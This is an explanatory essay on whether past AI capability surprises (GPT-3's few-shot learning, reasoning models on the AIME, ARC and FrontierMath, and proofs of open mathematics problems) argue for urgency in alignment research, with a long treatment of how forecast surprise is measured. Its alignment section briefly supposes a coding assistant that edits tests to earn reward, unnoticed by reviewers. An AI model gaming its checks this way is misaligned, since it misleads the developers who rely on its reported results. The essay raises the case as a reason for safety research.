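# Capability surprises as evidence for urgency in AI alignment research

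## What the argument says and how surprise is measured

A capability surprise is a result in artificial intelligence (AI) to which forecasters had assigned a low probability in advance. Candidates since 2020 include GPT-3, a language model that could perform new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and the gold-medal performance of AI systems in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Systems can also surprise forecasters by doing less than predicted, or doing it later. Some researchers see results that exceeded forecasts as a reason to work on AI alignment now, before the dangers are apparent. The strength of that reason depends partly on how many surprises there were and how large they were, which requires checking what forecasters wrote down.

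Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Developers train a modern system by rewarding outputs that do well on some signal, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the training process adjusts the system to earn more reward. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this goes wrong. The reward usually captures only part of what the developers wanted, so a system can learn to earn it without doing what they intended. The training data also never cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new one. For example, a coding assistant that is rewarded whenever a program passes the tests might learn to edit the tests. A programmer who reads the code will notice,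 but perhaps nobody will if the system's work is too advanced for anyone on the team to understand.

Checking for alignment is also harder than checking for ability. A developer can show that a system is able to do a task by having it do the task once. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with alignment research, which needs evidence that a system will not behave dangerously in untested conditions, even when someone pushes it to.

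### The four steps

The argument from surprise to urgency goes like this:

1. AI has repeatedly beaten expectations.
2. So dangerous capabilities may also come earlier than expected.
3. Alignment research needs lead time, meaning years of work before a safety method is ready for the systems that require it.
4. So the research should start before the risks are visible.

Few people state the whole argument this plainly, but its parts are easy to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI capabilities have consistently surprised experts for over a decade. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Jacob Steinhardt (2022) reviewed a contest in which paid forecasters had badly underestimated AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. He ended by hoping for more alignment work to keep pace with capabilities. Bengio and colleagues make much of the second half of the argument, saying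 that more computing power alone will not solve the safety problems and that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon.

A hypothetical case shows why lead time matters. Suppose a method for supervising some kind of system takes six years to develop, and forecasters' middle estimate puts that system ten years away. Researchers who trust the estimate can wait four years before starting. If the system arrives after five, they will have had only one of the six years they needed. Had they started at once, they would still have been a year short, but much better prepared. A fair chance that the system will come early is enough for the argument, so past surprises could matter either by moving the middle estimate or by widening the range of dates that people take seriously.

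The forecasters' record has no bearing on whether alignment research takes years, but it does matter for the inference from past surprises to early danger. That inference is an induction from results that are mostly exam scores to abilities such as breaking into networks or misleading an overseer. It requires that the surprises were mainly upward and that the abilities exams measure advance together with the dangerous ones.

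Deferring to whoever was least surprised cannot settle the matter either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

The conclusion also depends on how the harm from acting too early compares with the harm from acting too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Research is easier to abandon than a law, so starting it early carries less risk of entrenchment, but it could still be wasted on methods for systems that nobody ends up building.

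### Scores, dates and effects

Most precise forecasts about AI concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, it might contain a few thousand exam questions and be scored by the percentage a system answers correctly. Forecasters like benchmarks because they can check a prediction against a clear result on a known date. If they predicted 40% and the system gets 60%, they are surprised by its score.

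Other forecasts concern the date of a milestone. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, earlier than most participants in the 2022 tournament had expected. Surprises about scores can be converted into surprises about dates, and vice versa, using the rate at which forecasters expect scores to rise. If they expect a rise of 2 points a year, a result 6 points above the forecast has come three years early. If they expect 30 points a year, the same result has come about ten weeks early. A result can therefore leave quite different impressions depending on whether a headline reports the surprise in points or in years.

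The real-world effects of AI systems do not always follow their benchmark scores. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario of rapid progress, gives an example from 2025. Respondents to a forecasting survey had predicted a score of 88% on one benchmark by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. Yet OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. This complicates the alignment argument, because dangers are real-world effects and the best forecasting records are about benchmark scores.

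### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised a measure called the time horizon to narrow the gap. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because they considered the real-world meaning of benchmark scores unclear. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

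METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure an AI agent's time horizon. Skilled professionals attempt a collection of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against task length, and the agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes much faster. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

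METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reported that by November 2026 the leading models' horizon was about a work week and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A forecaster who misses a time horizon by a factor of two may have made only a small error, because the measurements are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increases by the same multiple can also differ in difficulty. *On the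 estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The measure is still an imperfect guide to real-world effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared the horizons that analysts infer from benchmark results with those that companies report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as those Google reported.

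### Probability, percentile and log score

For a yes-or-no question, the simplest measure of surprise is the probability forecasters gave the event beforehand. In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts gave the Olympiad gold 8.6% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists some of their distinguishing habits: they revise more often and in smaller steps, and they give probabilities like 3% or 7% where most people round to the nearest ten. Their misses are therefore harder to attribute to carelessness.

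When forecasters give a range for a quantity, the useful measure of surprise is the outcome's percentile, which is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below it. The percentile accounts for the width of the range and shows whether the outcome was higher or lower than expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. An outcome of 40 hours would be a mild upward surprise, since she gave about a one-in-five chance to that or more. An outcome of 100 hours would be far into the upper tail, but if her 80th percentile had been 200 hours, it would have fallen between her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March a new model's time horizon had been measured at about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I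 underestimated AI capabilities again* she wrote that she now expected more than 100 by December.

The log score measures surprise on a single scale, in bits. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the score is log2(1/p). An event given a 50% chance scores 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. An event given a 5% chance scores log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, which is slightly more surprising than four heads in a row. The Olympiad gold scores 3.5 bits for the domain experts and 5.4 for the superforecasters. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, their bits add, so a forecaster's surprise can be totaled over many questions.

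A low total is good, and a forecaster cannot expect to lower it by shading the truth. If an event has a real chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q × log2(1/p) + (1 − q) × log2(1/(1 − p)),

which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper too, but it barely separates a bad miss from a terrible one. When an event happens, a forecaster who said 5% gets a Brier score of 0.90 and one who said 1% gets 0.98. In bits the two are 4.3 and 6.6. For studying surprises, the log score is the better tool.

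### One outcome and a run of outcomes

Even good forecasters are sometimes surprised. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about one in twenty of the events given a 5% chance will occur. If such a forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. A critic who picks out that event and writes about it has not shown that the forecasts were flawed.

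A well-calibrated forecaster would see five or more hits out of twenty only about once in 400 such sets. The expected total surprise for a set is 5.7 bits, while five hits would give a total of 22.7 bits.

Suppose forecasters are systematically too slow about AI, so that events they put at 5% happen 25% of the time. One such event is then five times as likely as it would be if they were well calibrated, so a reader who had given this hypothesis a 1% chance should now give it about 5%. If three out of three such events happen, the odds grow 125-fold and the same reader should be at about 56%. Events that don't happen also count. If only one of twenty such events happens, the evidence favours good calibration by about 18 to 1. The same event can therefore be evidence for or against bias, depending on how many other forecast events did not happen.

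These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated, but questions about AI are usually related. One improvement in how companies train language models can raise scores in mathematics, law and programming at the same time, so three surprises in one summer may provide little more evidence than one.

Nobody can directly check a forecaster's calibration on a one-off event, because there is no run of cases to examine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. It proposes running tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and tracking who does well. Forecasts of any dangerous capability that no system yet has face the same problem, and calibration on benchmarks is the nearest substitute.

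### Memory and the dated forecast

After an event, people tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it hides how surprised people were. In AI, people can forget their surprise quickly. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how, within a year, reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, went from a novelty of uncertain importance to an ordinary tool for millions of people.

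The remark that "nobody expected this" can err in the opposite direction, by overstating the surprise. People who say it have rarely asked others what they expected. They tend to remember confident sceptics better than people who half expected the result, and they define "this" exactly only after seeing the result. Steinhardt believed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted progress on MATH even less accurately than the paid forecasters did. He had some grounds for this, since he had written at the time that the forecasts looked aggressive, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond current models. But he acknowledged that there were no preregistered predictions from researchers to check this against. His belief is plausible, but it can't be converted into a percentile or a number of bits. That summer he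 registered his own forecasts for the following year, as he recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

A dated forecast records who expected what, by when and how strongly, before anyone knows the answer. Dated forecasts are still subject to selection bias, because organisers choose which questions to ask and writers choose which resolved questions to retell, usually the startling ones. Testing whether AI forecasts err consistently in one direction therefore requires complete lists of questions, including those where the outcome landed near the median forecast.

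## GPT-3 and learning from a few examples

On 28 May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Training adjusts numbers in the model called parameters, or weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, and ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its type.

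At the time, a company that wanted a model to sort customer complaints would usually fine-tune one, which meant collecting thousands of labelled complaints and training the model further on them. The next job needed another dataset and another round of training. GPT-3 could attempt a new job with a handful of examples in its prompt and no further training.

### How few-shot learning works

One test in the paper used words whose letters had been rotated, so that the end of the word came first. A prompt for it could look like this:

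```
Put the letters back in order.
lyinevitab = inevitably
ectobj = object
dentstu = student
ketbas =
```

The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and if it has picked up the pattern, "basket" gets the highest. The program processes the first three pairs like any other text. Because every scrambled word in that text comes before its restored form, another restored form is likely to come next. The weights don't change, so the rotated letters have no effect on the next prompt. If that prompt pairs English sentences with French ones, the same model translates.

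Researchers call this few-shot learning when the prompt contains several examples, one-shot when it contains one, and zero-shot when it contains only an instruction. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a prompt usually had room for 10 to 100 examples.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the GPT-2 paper, had already explained why training on ordinary text might produce this ability. A system built for one task has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input, while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), since the right output for an English paragraph depends on whether someone wants a translation or a summary. In ordinary writing, the task is often part of the text. For example, GPT-2's training data included web pages that quote a French phrase and then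 give its meaning in English. Recognizing that a translation is coming helps a model predict the next words, so training pushes it towards inferring tasks even though nobody has labelled them.

It is less clear how much a model learns from the prompt. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 might be learning a skill from the examples or just recognising one it had learned in training, and that this might vary by task. It must have learned to translate in training, because a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to learn French. It is more likely to have learned invented words from the prompt. When the researchers defined "to screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed" at each other.

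### The experiment and its results

The researchers trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They tested each model on dozens of benchmarks with zero, one and a few examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tasks for three of the eight models.

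| Task | Examples in prompt | 1.3 billion parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| | 15 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Remove stray symbols from a word | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| | 100 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Add two three-digit numbers | 0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 34.2 |
| | 50 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 80.4 |

On LAMBADA, examples lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by almost 7 points and raised the largest model's by 10. Without examples, the prompt doesn't show that the answer must be exactly one word and must end the sentence. Examples show this, but they help only a model that can use them. In the symbol task, the gain from examples grew from 4 points to 26 and then to 59 as models got larger.

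To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its arithmetic answers, the researchers searched its training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that the model was calculating. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. But such a model would get many two-digit sums wrong, since 45% of them need a carry from the units column, and GPT-3 got all of its two-digit additions right.

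GPT-3 outperformed some fine-tuned models and trailed others. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71.2% without looking anything up, while a fine-tuned system that could look things up scored 68.0%. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for BERT-Large, an older fine-tuned model, and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model.

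GPT-3 also failed at some tasks that seem easy. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers tried rewording the prompt, but it did not help. GPT-3 scored 40% on the hardest round of a test of whether one statement follows from another, where guessing would give 33%. It got 47% on reading-comprehension questions from high-school English exams, against 90% for the best fine-tuned model. It could unscramble 38% of words whose letters had been rotated, but less than 1% of words spelled backwards. The researchers also noted that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

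### What researchers had predicted

Researchers had predicted the GPT-3 models' loss quite precisely. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and earlier work had found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation for training. The GPT-3 models stayed close to that curve through another hundredfold increase in computation.

In 2019 Radford and colleagues also speculated that a language model with enough capacity would begin to infer and perform tasks shown in its text, and they found that GPT-2's scores rose steadily with size. GPT-2 was still unimpressive at most tasks, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described its translation and question answering as rudimentary. Anyone who took the speculation seriously had some reason to expect a larger model to do better, but Radford and colleagues gave no probability,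 score or date.

Nobody seems to have predicted which skills would appear. The six smallest models all scored below 1% on three-digit addition, even with 50 examples, and also scored below 1% on reversed words. A researcher who had seen only those models would have had little reason to expect different results on the two tasks, yet the largest model reached 80% on addition and stayed below 1% on reversed words. Researchers dispute whether better measurements would have revealed a trend in advance.

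At least one group had published the opposite expectation. *Experience Grounds Language*, a 2020 paper by Yonatan Bisk and others that Brown and colleagues quote, argued that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Its evidence was that the latest doubling of model size had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. At that rate, the roughly 3.4 doublings from the previous record holder's 17 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion should have raised the score from 68% to about 73%. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples, slightly above that rough estimate, and 86% with them. Most of the surprise on this benchmark therefore came from putting examples in the prompt, which the trend in model size did not cover.

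### Reactions in 2020

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had used GPT-2 to generate poetry, described in detail how GPT-3 surprised him. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he wrote that he had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, but had thought from the results of other large models that returns to size were starting to diminish. He found GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from examples even more surprising, and he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that it would appear at the scale it did.

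Branwen was just as struck by researchers' response, reporting "remarkably little interest" and mostly dismissive public comments. In late October, 152 days after the paper, he could find no new model larger than the 17-billion-parameter one that preceded GPT-3. He put this down partly to hindsight bias. But he also estimated that training GPT-3 had cost about $5 million, and few laboratories could have spent that much, or trained such a model within five months, however interested they were.

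His impression of indifference also fits poorly with the paper's reception at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In December its award committee gave the GPT-3 paper one of three best-paper prizes and called it "a very surprising result" (NeurIPS, 2020). The committee's criteria included whether a paper was unexpected, so it had some incentive to choose those words. The four referees had been more divided in NeurIPS's reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). One called it unforeseen that a very big network could perform a language task without fine-tuning. Another pointed out that GPT-2 had already used the same method, and a third found the improvements "not that surprising", given how much more data and computing power the model had used. The meta-review, which summed up the case for acceptance, described the contribution as largely engineering.

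The sharpest criticism came from Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had spent a lot of time with GPT-2. "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", published within days of the paper's release, argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2, and that by 2020 everyone already knew from GPT-2 what scale could do. Nostalgebraist also found the few-shot results weaker than the paper's tone implied. On SuperGLUE, most of the benefit came from the first example, which did not look like a model learning as it went along.

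Nostalgebraist also thought that arithmetic was a poor test of few-shot learning. If GPT-3 had learned to add during training, it should not need 50 examples to work out that the task was addition, because the fiftieth sum adds no information to the first 49. If it was instead working out the rules from the examples, that would be a remarkable general ability, and the researchers should have tested it directly. In the comments, the blogger suggested testing whether the model could also learn an invented arithmetic in which the symbols follow unfamiliar rules.

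Daniel Kokotajlo replied that confirming the GPT-2 paper's prediction had some value, even if the prediction was familiar. Another commenter, dxu, asked what Nostalgebraist would have predicted for a 175-billion-parameter model before seeing the results. Nostalgebraist answered that scores would improve along existing trends, with fine-tuned models still well ahead on most tasks. That was broadly right, but dxu objected that it was too vague to be wrong, and that nobody could have drawn the curves for individual tasks in advance.

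One reader said the GPT-3 paper had raised their confidence from 60% to 90% that language models could be scaled up, and from 20% to 30% that "some sort of transformative AI" was less than five years away. Another reader, who had tried and failed to get GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic, went from below 30% to above 60% on whether current techniques would lead to superintelligence. The scaling hardly surprised the first reader, since an event given a 60% chance carries about 0.7 bits of surprise, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. Both readers reported their earlier beliefs after they had seen the paper.

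### How later models settled the argument

Part of the argument was about whether prompting would ever be useful. Nostalgebraist had found that spending a few days preparing a dataset gave better results than anything achievable without one, and later admitted not having realised that OpenAI meant few-shot learning as a practical approach. The enthusiasts were right about this. People now use language models mainly by describing what they want in a prompt, and most have never fine-tuned one.

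The gap with fine-tuned models was not permanent either. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, GPT-3 had scored 79.3% with examples in the prompt, and the best fine-tuned model had scored 85.6%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten examples. Some of GPT-3's failures also came from poor prompts. A reply to the blog post reported that a user, Matt Brockman, had closed half the gap on the word-meaning test by writing better prompts, without changing the model. The published scores were therefore a lower bound on what GPT-3 could do.

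The critics had a better case when they doubted that size alone would be enough. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure text prediction would hit limits, and they suggested learning goals from human feedback, reinforcement learning and training on images as ways past them. Developers have since used all three, so scale alone does not explain the success of later models. Nostalgebraist later wrote that the post "holds up well in hindsight", and it mostly does as a reading of the paper's numbers, but it was a poor guide to where the method was heading.

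Even Branwen, who was among the people most impressed by GPT-3, underestimated what would follow. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research plans, let alone start an arms race. He also asked in the essay whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards much larger models trained on video and robotics as well as text. The answer was "Roughly, yes", according to an editor's note from October 2025.

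### How much surprise the case documents

Nobody appears to have asked researchers in 2019 how a model of GPT-3's size would score on three-digit addition, or how likely it was to match fine-tuned systems from a prompt. Without such forecasts, we can't measure how much the results surprised the field. The evidence we have is testimony from people who already knew the outcome, some of whom had a stake in how surprising the results looked. Branwen was arguing that the experts had been wrong about scale, while Nostalgebraist was trying to restrain the hype.

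The testimony makes it likely that a good number of specialists were surprised. Branwen admitted his own mistake, and the award committee had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. But the referees' disagreement suggests that people who had followed GPT-2 closely were much less surprised. The record doesn't show which group was larger, so GPT-3 is weak evidence of how many experts were surprised.

The unevenness of GPT-3's skills is much better documented, because the evidence comes from test scores rather than anyone's memory. In early 2020 OpenAI could have estimated its next model's loss quite accurately without knowing whether the model would be able to add. This matters for alignment because a developer may be just as unable to predict which dangerous skills a larger model will have. If three-digit addition had been a dangerous skill, a team that tested only the six smallest models would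 have seen almost no sign of it.

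## Reasoning models and mathematics, 2024 to 2026

In their GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as one way to overcome the limits of pure text prediction. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition paper for strong secondary-school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

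Just over two years later, an Anthropic model working with a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. People had recorded forecasts for several of the intermediate results, so the surprise is easier to measure than it was for GPT-3.

### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its own method when it released a similar model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. The core of the method is a loop:

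1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a competition question whose answer is 204.
2. It writes a group of separate attempts, say 16, each with its own reasoning and final answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses each next word partly at random.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the text of the better attempts becomes more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

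The loop then repeats with other problems. How far an attempt moves the weights depends on its advantage, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It learns only from problems it solves some of the time, and as it improves, these include harder problems.

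A model can learn to reason without being shown how. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without giving it any worked solutions to imitate at this stage, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began checking its own steps. It also switched between languages mid-argument, which the reward did not penalize. For the released version, DeepSeek added training on readable examples. That model roughly matched o1 on the AIME, which meant a second company had caught up in about four months.

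The method needs many problems whose answers a program can check, which mathematics and programming provide. It gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model reached it by a lucky guess or a sound argument, a weakness that matters for the results below.

### More computation at answer time

Developers can also raise a reasoning model's score after training by letting it write for longer or attempt each problem more times. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

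Repeated attempts at a problem are powerful when something, such as a program that checks proofs, can identify a correct one. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Without a checker, developers can take a vote among a model's answers and use the most common one, but this works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers, the vote will usually pick the right answer. If it instead makes the same mistake 40% of the time, the vote will usually pick that mistake, and more attempts make this more certain.

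A reasoning model can score 10% or 25% on the same benchmark depending on how much its developer spends, so forecasters cannot rely on a single score for it.

### o3 and the ARC puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow, or to let loose squares fall to the bottom. Because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, remembering old puzzles does not help much.

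OpenAI announced o3, its successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. In a statement that day, reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on a hidden set of puzzles within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. At that pace, the rise to 75.7% would have taken more than half a century. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

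His praise carries some weight because he built the test to expose what he thought language models lacked. But like the reactions to GPT-3, it came after the result and can't be compared with a probability he stated beforehand.

Measuring from GPT-4o's 5% also overstates the jump. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt got GPT-4o to about 50% on a public set of the puzzles by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. By the end of that year's ARC contest, specialised systems had reached about 55% on hidden puzzles. The puzzle sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a forecaster who knew of these results would have seen o3 gain 20 or 30 points rather than 70. o3 had also trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles, and its last 12 points took the 172-fold increase in computation.

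### FrontierMath in December 2024

The o3 announcement also included a result on FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI had introduced six weeks earlier. Mathematicians had written several hundred new problems for it, ranging from Olympiad level to questions that might take a specialist days. They kept almost all of them unpublished so that models could not see the answers in training. Each answer is a number or another definite expression that a program can check and that is supposed to be nearly impossible to guess. The best models solved about 2% of the problems in November 2024, and OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25%.

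When the benchmark came out, Fields Medalist Terence Tao expected its problems to resist AI for at least several years. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields Medalist, thought that solving even one was well beyond what AI could do at the time. Neither gave a probability. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, gave a median forecast of a 25% score by the end of 2025. The score came a year earlier than he forecast, which is a substantial miss but much smaller than Tao's remark would suggest.

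Tao's remark also referred only to the hardest problems, as Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later explained. About a quarter of FrontierMath belonged to the easiest tier, so a model could in principle have scored 25% without solving any problem Tao had seen. Epoch did not disclose until after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. It said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them.

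Glazer was shocked by the result and expected o3 to get an easy Olympiad gold. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025 by a former Olympiad silver medallist, recounts this and argues that Glazer and the essayist had both inferred too much from one score. By then OpenAI had released o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, and reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could run Python programs. But the essayist knew of no recent Olympiad problem that o3-mini could solve, and on Hungarian school competitions it did about as well as the country's best 13- or 14-year-olds. It repeatedly failed a question about a grasshopper jumping along the number line that five Hungarian pupils of about that age had solved.

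The essay's explanation is that questions with numerical answers reward calculation. The key idea is often familiar to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty is computing the answer without a mistake. A proof more often needs an idea the solver has not used before.

Epoch AI had fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini's reasoning in 29 attempts at FrontierMath problems, 13 of which had reached the right answer. The readers agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable, and on about two-thirds of the attempts they rated it at least 3 out of 5 for finding relevant results. They were less impressed by its creativity. One said it had a few favourite ideas and made no progress once those ran out. About three-quarters of the attempts contained invented or misremembered material. In a substantial minority of the correct attempts, the model had skipped part of the intended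 reasoning. In one, it formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. Most of the correct attempts involved no such shortcut, so guesswork can't explain the whole score.

Differences in computation explain some of the rest. o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's test but 11% in Epoch's. When OpenAI released the full o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. The public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had let its version reason for much longer.

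The lower score makes the result look less early. A straight line from 2% in November 2024 to Besiroglu's forecast of 25% at the end of 2025 passes 10% around the end of March 2025, so the public version of o3 was almost exactly on his schedule. OpenAI's most expensive internal run was a year ahead of it, but nobody outside the company could do the same until months later. Besiroglu may not have had a straight line in mind, and his forecast was still too low, because public models had also passed 25% by the end of 2025.

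The sceptics' correction was also soon out of date. In July 2025, about four months after the essay, AI systems wrote proofs that earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where some quantity such as speed grows without limit in a finite time.

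On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spins faster as its core shrinks. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by a significant margin the most important proof an AI model had produced.

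OpenAI used repeated attempts on a very large scale. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems on 1 September. The company started with about 100 agents, which are semi-independent copies of the model, and increased the number to as many as 10,000. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and took about 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes work alone produced about 130 billion tokens of text and cost millions of dollars.

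"We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. If people with access to the model were surprised, outsiders had little hope of predicting the result. But Brown said this afterwards, and OpenAI had thought the attempt worth an expensive week. According to an account quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began the attempt because its internal model had suddenly improved and it had heard rumours that someone had solved two of the problems.

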